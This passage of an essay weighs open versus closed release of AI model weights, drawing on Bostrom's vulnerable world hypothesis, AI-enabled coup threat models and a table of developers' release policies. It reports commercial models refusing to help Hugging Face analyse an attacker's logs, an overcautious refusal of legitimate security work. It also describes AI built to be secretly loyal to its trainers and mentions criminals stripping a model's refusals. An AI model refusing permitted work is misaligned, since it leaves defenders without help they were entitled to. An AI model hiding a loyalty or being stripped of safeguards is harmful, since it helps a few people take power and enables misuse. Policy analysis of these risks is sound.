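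The curse doesn't fully explain the Chinese releases. Companies publish models partly to gain fame, customers and staff, so they might release a dangerous one even if they judged its effect on the public correctly. Commey similarly argues that an open developer gains users while the harms of misuse fall on other people, and that a closed developer earns money from restricting access whether or not that makes anybody safer.

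### If destruction became easy

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Governments would have struggled to keep the method secret, and a few hundred people willing to use it could have destroyed hundreds of cities.

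Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting in secret, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade.

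The more harm an attack can do, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Suppose five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Bostrom thinks civilisation might well survive this, because most cities would escape. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because a single success would be enough.

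This helps explain why biological skills are the most worrying ones for open release, although the evidence that current models provide them is thin. If a published model made such a pathogen that easy to produce, the trainer's motives would hardly matter afterwards. The outcome would depend on the apocalyptic residual among the holders and on whatever defences existed. The trainer's identity would matter a great deal before publication, because a different trainer might have recognised the danger.

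Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. A reply on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. It also warns against basing policy on extreme but very unlikely cases. The demand for data is fair, but data can't settle the matter, because a black ball need not follow any earlier trend. An extreme case is a good reason to test a model for particular skills before publishing it, but not to treat all open models as if they were easy nuclear weapons.

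Bostrom says that general protection from "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would need constant worldwide surveillance. He also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone buy a synthesis machine. Ordering DNA from these companies resembles using an AI model through an API instead of downloading its weights. The few companies that supplied the DNA or ran the models could refuse dangerous requests, but they would also gain power over everyone who depended on them.

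### The danger of a few holders

Keeping weights closed could create a different kind of catastrophe. In the first invented example, five holders seemed almost harmless because each had the same tiny chance of causing a catastrophe as an ordinary holder. If each instead had a 2 per cent yearly chance, their combined chance would be 9.6 per cent a year, about the same as for the 10,000 holders. Two per cent might be too high for a typical company, but an organisation that alone controlled the strongest AI would have opportunities that an ordinary holder lacks.

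Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy using AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development. A ruler normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but sufficiently advanced AI could replace them, and the leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to themselves. In a summary of the paper, Forethought also warns that a few people could gain exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup.

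Open release directly reduces the danger of exclusive access. If other companies, governments and civic groups can run a comparable model, they are more likely to notice and resist an attempted takeover. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier and which research they may do, though he accepts that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

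Dependence on closed models has already caused difficulties in an emergency. After the attack on Hugging Face, its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey reports that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, but the refusals would have been much more serious if nobody had published a capable model.

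Open weights also let smaller countries build on models they could not have trained. For example, Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Cheung and Wang. Tse and colleagues consider this wider influence over AI a major benefit of open release, but say it doesn't settle whether a particular model should be public.

Publishing weights can spread power only so far. Someone with a copy of K3 still has far fewer chips than OpenAI and no access to OpenAI's unreleased models. If that gap is large enough, the published model may not help much against a takeover. A published model with a hidden loyalty could even extend its trainer's influence to every organisation that used it, though outsiders could at least search the weights for that loyalty.

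Spreading capability can also help people who want to seize power. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that once open models can carry out advanced cyberattacks, a much smaller group could disrupt important systems at a critical moment. The group could succeed without being stronger than the state if it caused enough confusion while it acted.

Agreements to keep models closed carry their own risk. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) noted that a norm against acting alone helps groups that are already powerful to coordinate, and gave the example of a cartel of mafia bosses. A promise among the leading AI companies to withhold their weights could likewise protect the public, their profits or both. Hardware controls raise a similar problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports some of them but warns that governments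 or companies could use them to watch legitimate researchers or shut out competitors.

In deciding whether strong open models should exist at all, the concentration of power deserves at least as much attention as misuse by small groups. But concern about concentrated power is a much weaker reason to publish every model immediately and with all its capabilities. Resisting a takeover may require good software, analysis and cyber defence, but it doesn't require giving everyone help with dangerous pathogens. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, similarly reject the idea that we must choose between a few powerful laboratories and the spread of strong models without adequate oversight.

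### Nationality and release policy

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the best American models are closed. Webster notes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed. But this pattern has exceptions on both sides, so it doesn't mean that the danger from open release is specifically Chinese.

| Developer | Country | Release policy | Known safety checks on published models |
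|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Closed flagships; published gpt-oss | Tested versions fine-tuned to be more dangerous |
| Meta | United States | Published its strongest Llama models | No public assessment of its newest series under its own safety framework by July 2025 |
| Mistral | France | Known for open-weight models | A framework for moderating inputs, without further capability tests, by July 2025 |
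| Moonshot AI | China | Publishes its flagships | British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking skills before its weights were public |
| ByteDance | China | Keeps Doubao closed | No Doubao weights to check |

The entries for Meta and Mistral come from Özcan and colleagues, who found that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Timing also varies within each country. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and published the largest version's weights 264 days after announcing the model, according to Commey. It published gpt-oss on the day it announced it.

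For harm caused by people who have the weights, the release policy matters far more than the trainer's nationality. A criminal group could have downloaded K3, run it on the same server and removed its refusals just as easily if an American company had published identical weights. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, the group would have had to use Moonshot's API or find another model.

The trainer's nationality matters more for the other two parts of the risk. The trainer's government can demand access to unreleased models or block their release. Chinese law also affects how models answer political questions, though GLM-5.2 shows that the effect varies between developers. A foreign ministry has good reason to care about both, even if criminals in its own country could do the same damage with a model from anywhere.

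Nationality is also a poor predictor of whether a company will release its next model openly. Baidu stopped defending closed models within a few months of R1's success, and Alibaba kept its largest models closed for two years before releasing one. A safety rule that applied only to Chinese companies' models would cover Doubao, which nobody outside ByteDance can download, but miss an equally capable American model that anyone could download.
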